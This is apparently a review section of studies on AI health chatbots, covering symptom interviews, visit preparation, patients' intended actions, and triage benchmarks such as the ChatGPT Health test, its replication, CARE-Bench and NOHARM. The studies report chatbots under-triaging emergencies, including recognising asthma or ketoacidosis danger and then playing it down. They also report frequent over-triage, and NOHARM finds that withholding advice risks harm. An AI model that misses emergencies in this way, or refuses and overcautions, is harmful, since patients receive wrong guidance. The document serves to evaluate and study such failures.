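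Google researchers ran three of the studies. Breda and colleagues tested SymptomAI through the Fitbit app. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tested Wayfinding AI, a chatbot the researchers had trained to ask users for details. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that helps people prepare for an appointment. The fourth study, *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026), comes from Infermedica, which makes the public symptom checker Symptomate. It compared Symptomate's questionnaire with a conversational version.

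| Study | Comparison | Size | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breda and colleagues | Five interviewing styles, assigned at random | 13,917 people | Accuracy |
| Sayres and colleagues | An ordinary chatbot and a questioning one, used in random order | 130 people | Satisfaction |
| Tan and colleagues | Minimal instructions or structured preparation, assigned at random | 802 people | Satisfaction, feeling prepared, clinicians' ratings |
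| Marecka and colleagues | Questionnaire or conversation, chosen by the user | 116,890 completed sessions | Intended action |

None of the four measured health.

### Guided interviews and accuracy

Breda and colleagues ran their study from June 2025 to April 2026. About 40,000 Fitbit users enrolled, and 13,917 finished at least one conversation with a randomly assigned version of SymptomAI. All five versions used Gemini 2.0 Flash. The basic version let users decide what to mention, while the other four had to ask questions before giving a final list of five possible diagnoses. Those four could ask at most two questions per turn, usually for no more than six turns.

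Participants reported any diagnosis they had received from a healthcare provider, either straight after the conversation or in a survey two weeks later. This gave the researchers 1,228 usable conversations with a diagnosis to check against. Clinicians reviewed the 517 that were available when their part of the study began.

A list counted as accurate if the reported diagnosis was among its five entries. The two versions that followed the standard medical-school questions were accurate in 75.6% of cases, and the two that chose their own questions in 71.4%. Breda and colleagues report that the four questioning versions were on average 27.34% more accurate than the basic one (p < 0.001), but they don't say whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. The basic version was accurate in about 46% of cases if the difference is in percentage points, or about 58% if it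 is relative.

The increase seems more likely to be in percentage points than relative to the starting rate. If the 517 conversations were split evenly among the five versions, a relative increase, from 58% to 73.5%, would give a p-value of about 0.002, which is higher than the one reported. Either way, questioning put the right diagnosis on the list for at least 15 more people in every hundred.

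Part of this gap may arise simply because some conversations with the basic version ended without a list of diagnoses, so they could not include the right one. However, the researchers removed conversations that contained too little information to support any diagnosis. The basic version probably produced more than its share of those, so removing them would have made it look better than it was.

One published conversation shows how questioning can fail. The user typed "Fatigue", and the model replied with four questions at once. The user answered "Headache", and the model asked five more. When the user finally said the fatigue had lasted about a year, the model gave a general list of causes, including thyroid and autoimmune disease, and advised seeing a professional. The user's reported diagnosis was Hashimoto's disease, an autoimmune disease of the thyroid. In another conversation, which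 the clinicians rated highly, the model asked only a few questions at a time. The user reported having cloudy urine and an urgent need to urinate for three days, and the model correctly listed a urinary tract infection first.

The difference between the standard questions and the model's own could easily be chance (p = 0.155). Wong and colleagues found something similar with MedClarify, where most of the improvement came from asking questions at all. But all four of SymptomAI's questioning versions had detailed instructions, so the choice of questions may still matter.

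Breda and colleagues also gave the finished transcripts to newer Gemini models, which produced only slightly better lists. A stronger model may not be able to make up for facts that nobody asked about. Errors in the reported diagnoses could also limit any model's score. The newer models might have done better if they had conducted the interviews themselves.

### The comparison with clinicians

Three family physicians reviewed the 517 conversations. For each conversation, two of them read the transcript with the model's diagnoses hidden, and each listed five diagnoses. The third ranked their lists and the model's without knowing the source of each, then checked all three against the diagnosis the user had reported.

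Breda and colleagues report that the physicians ranked SymptomAI's list first in 53.3% of cases, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Its lists were also more accurate than the physicians', with an odds ratio of 2.47. That ratio is based only on cases where either SymptomAI or the physician, but not both, had listed the reported diagnosis, so it doesn't mean that SymptomAI was right two and a half times as often across all cases. SymptomAI had listed the diagnosis in about 71% of the cases where only one of them did.

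The physicians were at a disadvantage because they had to rely on an interview the model had conducted and couldn't ask questions, examine anyone or look anything up. Breda and colleagues think this had only a subtle effect, since SymptomAI also did better on the conversations the physicians considered most complete. That is a reasonable partial answer, but a physician might have taken the interview in a different direction after the first reply.

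SymptomAI's lead also came mainly from cases where the physicians were unsure. When they felt confident in their own lists, they and SymptomAI did about equally well. An unsure doctor in a clinic would normally ask more questions, examine the patient or order a test. The comparison is good evidence that the model can get more out of a fixed transcript than a physician can, but it doesn't show which would do better with a patient.

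SymptomAI's first suggestion was often wrong. When a newer Gemini model graded all 1,228 conversations, it found the reported diagnosis in first place in 43% and in the top five in 73%. Among the larger categories, the top-five rate ranged from 60% for hormonal, metabolic and kidney conditions to 90% for mental health. A user who takes the first suggestion as the answer will be misled more often than the main results suggest.

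### Whose diagnoses count

Breda and colleagues checked SymptomAI's answers against diagnoses that users reported themselves and may have misremembered or misunderstood. Some people already had a diagnosis when they opened the app and may have described their symptoms the way their doctor had. Others saw SymptomAI's list before their appointment and could have mentioned it to the doctor. Either effect would make SymptomAI look more accurate than it was.

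The researchers also recruited a second sample of 1,509 people from a general survey panel. SymptomAI's top five diagnoses included the reported one for 78% of them. But all of them were describing an illness that a provider had already diagnosed, and they answered a preset written questionnaire. The result suggests that the system's accuracy isn't limited to Fitbit users, but it doesn't test the system's interviewing.

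The accuracy figures also leave out people who never saw a provider, which is a more serious omission. If SymptomAI listed only harmless conditions for someone with a dangerous one, and that person stayed at home, they would have had no diagnosis to report. A wrong list could do the most damage to users like this.

### Do people like being asked?

An accurate interview helps little if people give up halfway through. Sayres and colleagues studied this in 163 people who brought their own health questions. They interviewed 33 over three rounds while developing Wayfinding AI, then ran a randomised comparison among the other 130.

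In the first round, eight of ten people preferred a chatbot that asked questions for at least four turns before answering over one that answered immediately. One said it felt more like talking to a doctor. In the second round, only one person in ten directly answered the chatbot's questions. Its replies had become longer, and the questions appeared in different places, so people missed them or thought they were optional. One participant thought they were rhetorical. This supports Hua and colleagues' worry about questions placed at the end of a long answer.

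For the randomised comparison, Sayres and colleagues moved Wayfinding AI's answer into a separate column and left its questions in the main conversation. Each participant used both Wayfinding AI and the model it is based on, the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order and for at least three minutes each. In the conversations that participants shared, 90.1% of the ordinary model's first replies contained no questions, compared with 4.2% of Wayfinding AI's.

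Participants preferred Wayfinding AI for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, and how well it tailored its replies and understood their goals. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which chatbot they would choose next time. Conversations about the cause of symptoms were longer with Wayfinding AI (5.0 turns on average, compared with 3.3), but those about other topics did not differ significantly in length.

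The two chatbots also had different layouts, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the extra column. The ordinary model may not represent current chatbots, since the versions of ChatGPT that Pu and colleagues tested often asked for more information. Sayres and colleagues didn't check whether either chatbot's answers were correct.

### Preparing for an appointment

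Tan and colleagues tested a more modest use of chatbots, preparing people to see a doctor rather than diagnosing them. They randomly assigned 5,960 adults in the Google Health app to one of three chatbots, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The control chatbot had brief instructions to stay on health topics, avoid giving medical advice and keep a summary for the appointment. The other two gathered some background, explained what to expect, answered general questions, suggested topics to raise and summarised the conversation. These two differed mainly in reply length, and the researchers combined their results.

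Most people never started a conversation. The analysis covers 866 conversations with 802 people. Users rated 460 of these conversations, and clinicians who didn't know the study design rated 272 that had covered all the user's goals.

| Share with a positive rating | Control | Structured preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Users felt prepared for the visit | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Users felt confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
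| Users were satisfied | 62.0% | 74.0% |
| Clinicians rated every step comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Clinicians rated every step medically safe | 96.4% | 93.7% |

All the differences except the one in safety were statistically significant. Safety ratings were not clearly worse with the added structure, but 272 conversations are too few to rule out a rare harm. The groups also differed somewhat after the exclusions. People using structured preparation were more often about to see a specialist (35.2% compared with 22.7%). Adjusting for this and other differences left the advantages in preparedness, knowing what to ask and satisfaction largely intact.

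Questioning was only one part of the structured chatbot, so it may not be the part that helped. Clinicians also found it the least thorough part, rating the background gathering comprehensive in 74.6% of the structured conversations, compared with about 90% or more for every other step. Tan and colleagues point out that they hadn't designed the chatbot to take a full history.

Users' ratings did not correlate significantly with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. Tan and colleagues conclude that satisfaction can't be used to measure clinical quality. Their test looked for a correlation stronger than 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement, so a weaker one is still possible. Even then, a developer who relied on users' ratings would miss many of the conversations that clinicians rated poorly.

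### What people plan to do

Advice can help only if people follow it. Marecka and colleagues looked at what people planned to do after using Symptomate between January and August 2025. Visitors could choose a questionnaire with fixed answer options or a chatbot that let them type freely, and 86% of completed sessions used the questionnaire. In both, the same probability-based program chose the questions and the level of care to recommend. The study therefore compares two ways of questioning users and has no group that wasn't questioned.

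The conversation took longer than the questionnaire, a median of 8 minutes 21 seconds compared with 4 minutes 25 seconds, partly because users had to wait for the language model. It also collected slightly more symptoms and risk factors, a median of 36 compared with 32. The largest difference was in recent stress, which came up in 13.3% of conversations and 1.0% of questionnaires. This is probably mostly because the chatbot asked an open question about recent changes in the user's life, and the questionnaire had no equivalent. Suicidal thoughts came up about equally often in both.

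After receiving the advice, users could fill in a short survey about what they intended to do. The table shows the share of respondents who planned to follow the advice, adjusted for age and sex.

| Advice | Questionnaire | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Look after yourself | 61.9% | 85.4% |
| See a doctor | 32.3% | 28.5% |
| See a doctor within 24 hours | 33.1% | 30.6% |
| Go to an emergency department | 10.5% | 23.7% |
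| Call an ambulance | 4.9% | 11.5% |
| **All advice** | **29.2%** | **34.3%** |

The conversation may have made people more willing to follow advice at the two extremes, but the evidence is weak. Users chose their version, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Only 54% of people who began a conversation finished it, compared with 73% for the questionnaire. The survey was answered by 31.2% of those who finished a conversation and 5.9% of those who finished a questionnaire, so about one in six people who started a conversation told Infermedica their plans, compared with about one in 23 who started a questionnaire. People who finished and answered the survey were probably more inclined to trust the advice.

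The low figures for emergencies are more striking than the difference between the versions. After a conversation, fewer than a quarter of respondents told to go to an emergency department planned to do so, and only about one in nine of those told to call an ambulance planned to call one. Some may have been testing the site with invented symptoms, and others may have planned to get help another way. Still, the figures suggest that even correct emergency advice might not get most people to hospital.

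Following advice helps only if the advice is right. The largest rise, in percentage points, was for self-care, and if a chatbot misses an emergency, it does more harm when it persuades the user to stay at home. Marecka and colleagues didn't check the advice in individual sessions. In an early internal test, 73% of the medical details that the language model extracted from users' messages were correct, so it could have passed some wrong symptoms to the program that chose the advice. In another internal test of 120 written cases, the two versions performed about equally well.

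Cheng (2026), writing for the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of both what patients planned to do after using an AI symptom checker and the care they actually received. Patients became less uncertain and used healthcare more appropriately. Measuring the care people receive is more useful than only surveying their intentions, but "appropriate" depends on someone judging correctly what each patient needed. For example, a fall in visits is an improvement only if the people who stayed at home didn't need one.

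### Has anyone measured health?

Of the four main studies, Tan and colleagues came closest to answering this question, by asking users two weeks later how their appointment had gone. Of the 95 people who replied, only 59 had seen a clinician. In the structured group, 33 of 46 had raised the topics they had prepared, compared with 9 of 13 in the control group. These shares are similar, and the groups are too small to show whether preparation changed the visit, let alone the patient's health.

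Breda and colleagues had physical measurements from participants' Fitbits. Among 1,546 people whom SymptomAI diagnosed with a respiratory infection, signals such as heart rate and sleep shifted in the days before they opened the app. This supports the diagnoses as a group, because people with infections should show such changes. It can't show that the conversation helped anyone recover, since the changes began before the conversation.

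Serious harm is probably rare, so a trial that measured it would have to be much larger than any of these. Suppose one user in 1,000 came to serious harm after an ordinary chat, and a guided interview halved that risk. Researchers would need about 47,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Symptomate recorded more completed sessions than that in 28 weeks, so finding enough users is possible. Following them up would be harder, because 94% of people who completed its questionnaire didn't answer a short survey at the end.

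## How often does the advice miss an emergency or risk harm?

Nobody has followed enough chatbot users to count the emergencies that chatbots miss. Researchers mostly rely on written cases for which doctors have agreed how urgently the patient needs care. In the best-known test, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the doctors had agreed was needed. In another, 15 chatbots under-triaged 5.5%. The choice of cases and the required form of answer can change these results so much that neither figure measures the risk to an ordinary user.

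### The ChatGPT Health test

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, began testing ChatGPT Health two days after its launch in January. They wrote 30 scenarios covering 21 areas of medicine and made two versions of each scenario. One version gave only symptoms and history, while the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They presented each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, producing 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced barriers to care.

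Each message told ChatGPT Health to answer with one of four letters, which stood for "monitor at home", "see a doctor within weeks", "see a doctor within 24–48 hours" and "go to the emergency department now". It had to choose even if it would normally ask questions first. Three physicians set the correct level of urgency for each vignette using published guidelines, and they agreed closely (0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Half the vignettes had one correct level, and the other half were borderline, with two neighbouring levels acceptable. The table shows the results for the vignettes with one correct level.

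| Correct advice | Scenarios | Responses | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8% | – |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 21.9% | 1.2% |
| Go to the emergency department | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | – | 51.6% |

The often-quoted figures of 35% for non-urgent cases and 48% for emergencies are the shares that ChatGPT Health got right, so its error rates were 65% and 52%.

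Most of the errors on non-urgent cases came from the versions without test results. ChatGPT Health gave advice that was too urgent in 95% of responses to those versions, compared with 34% when the message included normal findings. Some of this caution is easy to defend. For example, one of the four home-care scenarios was a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, and 31 of the 32 responses to it recommended seeing a doctor or going to hospital.

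### Two patients behind the 52%

The emergency figure comes from only two scenarios. In one, a 36-year-old with asthma has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the other, a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes has diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 28 of 32 responses for the asthma patient (88%) and 5 of 32 for the diabetic patient (16%), so the overall miss rate depends heavily on which emergencies are tested.

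All 33 wrong answers recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. The explanations often identified the danger and then played it down. In one asthma response, ChatGPT Health described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. It also recognised "early or mild" ketoacidosis but did not treat it as an emergency.

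Ramaswamy and colleagues suspected that ChatGPT Health recognises emergencies with classic symptoms but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is progressing. They added four textbook emergencies (a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and all 128 of ChatGPT Health's responses were correct. Including these responses would lower the miss rate to 17% (33 of 192). But the researchers chose this mix of cases too, so 17% is not a better estimate of the risk to users.

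One of the journal's reviewers also pointed out that changing the patient's race, gender or circumstances had little effect on most answers. The 960 responses therefore amount to far fewer independent tests. Running the asthma case 32 times shows how consistently ChatGPT Health mishandled that case, but provides little evidence about how it handles other emergencies.

According to Pulse, a British magazine for GPs, OpenAI responded that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model. The researchers acknowledge both points but argue that real users describe their symptoms less completely than the vignettes did, so the true error rate is probably higher.

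### Reassurance from friends

ChatGPT Health was more likely to change its advice when friends or relatives had played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). This result applies only to the borderline vignettes. The advice differed from the answer to the basic version in 32 of 240 responses (13.3%) when the vignette included a reassuring comment, and in 8 of 240 (3.3%) when it did not.

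Changes were therefore about four times as common with the comment. The odds ratio, about twelve, is larger partly because odds aren't the same as percentages, but mainly because the statistical model compares responses within each case, and responses were much easier to change in some cases than in others.

A change in advice wasn't necessarily an error. Of the 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care. Only 3 of all 480 borderline responses fell below the least urgent acceptable level. Among the clear cases that needed care within 48 hours or sooner, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 13.4% with the reassuring comment and 17.9% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment shows that a friend's opinion can influence the advice in borderline cases, but not that it makes ChatGPT Health miss more emergencies.

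The test found no significant effect of race or gender, though it was too small to rule one out. ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients in 19 of 112 clear urgent cases and white patients in 16 of 112.

### Inconsistent crisis messages

ChatGPT Health can also display a banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, an American helpline. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, again writing two versions of each and testing each version under 16 conditions. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses. Ten of the 14 versions never triggered it.

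In one scenario, a patient had thought about a way to end their life. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and history, and in none when it also included normal test results, which had no bearing on the patient's risk of suicide.

In Mount Sinai's announcement *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the study's senior author, Girish Nadkarni, describes the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk". The evidence for a reversal is thin. The alert banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients who had a method in mind, and in 23 of 96 responses to those with active suicidal thoughts but no method, with all 23 coming from one scenario. The researchers told the journal's reviewers that they had found no systematic relationship between the banner and severity. Unpredictable alerts are still a serious fault, although a response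 without the banner may have told the user to get help in its text.

### The same emergencies in other formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the results depend on the form of the question and answer. They took the 60 vignettes in their reference form, meaning a patient with no reassuring comment and no obstacle to care, and gave them to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used four formats:

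- the original message, with its required letter;
- the original wording without the answer instructions, so that the model could reply freely;
- a rewrite in a patient's own words, with a free reply;
- the same rewrite, with a reply of exactly one letter.

A physician checked whether the rewrites kept the same facts and urgency, and the researchers replaced eight that didn't. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also sorted all the free-text replies into the four levels of urgency.

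Across all 60 vignettes, accuracy varied only modestly with the format, between 79% and 84%, but the format made a large difference on the four vignettes behind the original emergency figure. The table shows how many responses were under-triaged. ChatGPT Health answered each vignette under 16 conditions, while the six models each answered the reference form twice. A range means the two scoring models disagreed.

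| Emergency | ChatGPT Health, original format | Six models, original format | Six models, patient's words, free reply | Six models, patient's words, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4–5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
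| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6–9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| **All four** | **52%** | **17%** | **50%** | **21%** |

The original wording with a free reply gave a rate of 35%.

The models' free replies to the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis help explain the difference. The advice was to check blood sugar and ketones (acids that build up without insulin) now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. A patient with ketoacidosis who followed this plan would end up in hospital. But the scoring models had instructions to judge the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, and the four-level scale has no level between care within 24–48 hours and going to the emergency department now. As a result, they often recorded "be seen today" as care within 24–48 hours.

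When the models had to answer the same message with a single letter, they chose the emergency department in all 12 responses. This format left no room for conditions and, in this case, made the models look safer.

Making a model answer with a letter can also have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text replies but chose the emergency letter in only 4 of 25. Gemini 3.1 Pro also recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text replies, but it never chose the emergency letter. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats. Because the effect differs between cases and models, adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the 52%.

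### What the replication leaves open

Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region. Their results show that the 52% figure doesn't apply to chatbots in general, but not how ChatGPT Health would have done in another format.

To compare like with like, they looked up ChatGPT Health's original answers to the four reference vignettes and found one miss, or 25%. That figure probably understates how often the product misses emergencies. In the asthma case that listed only symptoms, ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department under just one of the 16 conditions, which happened to be the reference form.

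Other results also suggest that the format alone didn't cause ChatGPT Health's errors. With test results included, it missed the asthma emergency in 13 of 16 responses, while the six other models recognized it every time in the same format. When given only the asthma patient's symptoms, GPT-5.2 also chose emergency care under all 16 conditions. Most likely, ChatGPT Health, which the original team recorded as running on the smaller GPT-5 mini, handled this patient badly in January 2026.

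It's not clear that all of those answers were unsafe. The original researchers judged, based on asthma guidelines, that the asthma patient had to go straight to the emergency department, but the physician who checked the replication disagreed. The disagreement matters because 28 of the 33 misses involved this patient.

The replication also can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored. The models wrote a new answer for each format, and a model might have reasoned differently when choosing a letter than when writing a paragraph. The two would be easier to separate if one group of doctors judged the same answers both as prose and as letters.

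### What a ban on questions removes

Both the original test and the replication ended after one answer. The original also told ChatGPT Health to choose a level even if it would normally ask for more information. This makes answers easy to compare, which helps test whether race or a friend's comment affects them, but it leaves out follow-up questions that could change the advice.

Of the free-form replies to messages in the patient's own words, 37% asked the patient a direct question, and 60% made more urgent care depend on something the model didn't yet know. On the four emergency vignettes, 34 of 48 replies made more urgent care conditional in this way. A patient might answer that their ketones were high, and the model could then send them to hospital. The test treats the first reply as the final advice, so it doesn't measure whether the model would reach the right advice after the patient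 answered or ignore the answer.

Asking questions wouldn't have solved every problem. ChatGPT Health misjudged how urgent the asthma patient's case was even though it already had the test results. These included a low oxygen level and a peak flow, a measure of how fast someone can breathe out, at 62% of the patient's personal best.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend a test with several turns and the patient's answers written in advance. Any model that asked about ketones, for example, would get the same reply. Researchers could then score the final advice without relying on a simulated patient that might volunteer too much information.

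### Psychiatric emergencies

Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found far fewer missed emergencies. They tested 28 combinations of a psychiatric problem and a type of risk, such as depression with self-neglect, each in four versions from routine to emergency, for a total of 112 vignettes. GPT-5.4 wrote the vignettes, and a psychiatrist on the research team checked them all. Claude Opus 4.6 turned them into messages written as if from patients or people close to them.

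The 15 chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). In all 23, they recommended care within 24–48 hours. Their explanations often noted that the person was deteriorating badly or couldn't protect themselves, but wasn't suicidal or violent. As with the asthma patient, the chatbots seemed to give too much weight to the absence of a familiar danger sign.

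The much more common error was excessive urgency, which accounted for 763 of the 786 wrong answers.

| Correct level | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Routine care | 46.2% |
| Assessment within a week | 19.6% |
| Assessment within 24–48 hours | 52.4% |
| Immediate assessment | 94.4% |

Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. The chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in similar ways but drew the lines between levels in different places, so the tradeoff seems to come mainly from how low each one sets its threshold for advising urgent care.

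The correct level was uncertain for many cases. Fifty clinicians rated the vignettes, and two clinicians who rated the same case agreed only 63% of the time. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots missed 8.1% of the emergencies on which at least 75% of the clinicians agreed. Microsoft, which makes a competing health chatbot, paid for these ratings, and three of the researchers were its employees or contractors.

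Free replies didn't increase missed emergencies here. With a general instruction to recommend next steps in one sentence, the models identified 96.2% of emergencies. This may be because the messages contained all the facts needed to choose a level, so the models had less reason to make their advice conditional. The messages were also long, with a median of 564 words, and gave the models much more information than a message like "I've had a bad headache since this morning."

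Weilnhammer and colleagues also cite a test of OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool, on the ChatGPT Health vignettes. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, and all of these errors occurred when the message gave only symptoms. Results on the same cases can therefore differ greatly between products.

### Giving advice before there is enough information

CARE-Bench, the test by Hua and colleagues, comes closer to measuring the behaviour that the ChatGPT Health test did not allow. It reveals a patient's information in up to three stages and scores the advice after each one. The models write ordinary replies, and GPT-5.5 classifies each reply by whether it mainly asks for more information or recommends self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care.

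Hua and colleagues compared 11 models on 269 stages from 123 cases. When the patient hadn't yet said enough, asking for more information was the main action in only 19.0% of replies. Adding a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. The most common mistake was recommending non-urgent care too early.

This is consistent with Pu and colleagues' finding that most answers from current ChatGPT models ask for more details, because a reply can ask a question and still tell the user what to do before they answer it. Hua and colleagues worry that a user may act on that advice and never mention the symptom that would have changed it.

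The table shows how six of the models handled urgent care. A reply counts as a miss if the patient had already said enough to show they needed urgent care and the reply didn't recommend it, even if it asked a question instead.

| Model | Missed urgent care, no instruction | Missed urgent care, short instruction | False alarms, no instruction | False alarms, short instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
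| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 9.8% | 18.3% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.9% | 11.8% | 26.6% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6% | 13.7% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 5.9% | 19.6% | 20.2% | 6.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1% | 37.3% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 86.3% | 56.9% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

HuatuoGPT-o1, a model built for healthcare, missed more urgent cases than any other model, so medical training alone doesn't guarantee safer advice. The short instruction helped some models, but Gemini Flash Lite missed more than three times as many urgent cases with it than without it. With only 51 urgent stages, each miss adds about two percentage points to a model's miss rate, so small differences between models mean little.

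Accuracy was higher when Hua and colleagues scored only the last stage of each case, by which point the model had all the patient's information. On the public part of the test, it rose from 46.5% to 59.2% without the instruction and from 58.4% to 73.9% with it. A test that starts with a complete case can therefore make a model look safer than it would be in a conversation where the facts come out gradually.

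The 19.0% may be somewhat too low because Hua and colleagues limited replies to about 225 words, which could have cut off questions that a model put at the end. The limit may have affected 14.3% of the replies written without the instruction. In a separate check of 120 replies, one human reviewer agreed with GPT-5.5's sorting 95% of the time and the other 85%. The second reviewer differed most on replies that the limit had cut short or that began with a question.

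### Triage from hospital records

*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) uses real hospital records to demonstrate SAFE-Triage, a set of methods for evaluating triage tools. The team built two tools. In one, GPT-5.2 did all the triage, following structured instructions. The other, which is more like older symptom checkers, used a statistical model to choose the level of urgency. It interviewed the patient with mostly preset yes-or-no questions, while a language model handled the wording and suggested diagnoses.

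The researchers compared both tools' urgency ratings with those that triage nurses had recorded for 10,030 emergency-department visits, on a five-level American scale. The GPT-5.2 tool chose a less urgent level than the nurse in 13.1% of cases, compared with 29.8% for the other tool. It chose the same level as the nurse in 57.5% of cases, compared with 42.8% for the other tool.

These under-triage rates include errors that would not have led a patient to stay at home. Of the patients whom nurses had put in the most urgent category, GPT-5.2 placed 67.1% in a lower one, almost always the next one down. Both categories are for people who need emergency care, so the error would affect how quickly a hospital treated someone who had already arrived. The other tool placed 45.1% of these patients at least two levels too low.

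The nurses could also see the patients and measure their vital signs, while the tools had only the patient's background and account of the illness. All 10,030 patients in the records were later admitted to hospital, and nurses had put just 43 of them in the two least urgent categories. The comparison therefore can't show whether either tool would recognise someone who could safely stay at home.

Heerschap and colleagues tested the interviews separately, using 40 cases and simulated patients. Two critical-care doctors scored the results from 1 to 6. The GPT-5.2 tool scored lowest on whether it asked enough relevant questions (5.18) and highest on clarity (5.98). The other tool also scored lowest on its questions (4.08). Its simulated patient answered "no" whenever the record didn't mention a symptom, so the tool could treat missing information as evidence that the symptom was absent. The doctors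 also knew which tool they were scoring, which may have influenced their scores.

In a smaller test of dangerous conditions, the researchers ran the GPT-5.2 tool 20 times on each of 12 cases, four each of stroke, heart attack and a blood clot in the lungs. The tool put the right condition first in 63 of 80 runs for stroke, 58 of 80 for heart attack and 44 of 80 for a blood clot in the lungs. A wrong first diagnosis could falsely reassure a patient who reads it, even if the triage advice is right.

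### Harm from what the advice leaves out

Triage tests score one decision, but medical advice can also cause harm by recommending the wrong drug or leaving out a necessary test. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) scores these decisions individually. The latest version of its benchmark, NOHARM, contains 100 cases and 1,000 variants, with 4,249 possible actions. For each case, three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9, weighing its expected benefit against its expected harm.

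The model makes an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 to 9, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 1 to 3. The further the rating is from 5, the more severe the potential harm. Ratings from 4 to 6 count as uncertain, and the model is not penalized for including or omitting those actions.

The method is easiest to see with someone whose headache became agonising within a minute. The actions and ratings below are invented.

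| Possible action | Rating | If the model recommends it | If the model leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the emergency department now | 9 | Correct | Severe harm by omission |
| Don't drive yourself | 7 | Correct | Mild harm by omission |
| Write down when the pain started | 5 | Not scored as harm | Not scored as harm |
| Take a migraine drug and wait two hours | 2 | Moderate harm by commission | Correct |
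| Wait for a GP appointment next week | 1 | Severe harm by commission | Correct |

A reply that said only "Rest in a dark room and drink some water" could cause severe harm because it doesn't tell the patient to go to the hospital, even though nothing in it is obviously dangerous. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rate it that way.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four medical tools that search reference sources before answering. They found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and the four medical tools made the fewest severe errors. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model tested. This supports OpenAI's argument that refusing to answer has downsides, though the comparison assumes that the patient gets no other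 advice.

The scores measure the harm that could result if someone followed the advice exactly and did nothing else, not actual injuries to patients. The model that marked the answers also often treated an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions were of counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the answer might well provide anyway.

However, doctors don't always fill the gaps. In a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians, Wu and colleagues found that access to AI improved the physicians' plans for these patients. But the physicians often left out appropriate recommendations from GPT-5.4, and their plans still scored below those of many AI systems working alone.

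NOHARM's cases differ from a layperson's chat. They come from written questions that primary-care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists, which the researchers altered to protect patients' identities. A doctor had already taken the history, picked out the relevant facts and ordered some tests, and the reviewers added any missing details that were needed. Most of the cases were puzzling but not urgent, so the benchmark provides little evidence about sudden emergencies. A person at home can't carry out many of the scored actions alone, such as ordering a blood test or prescribing an antibiotic.

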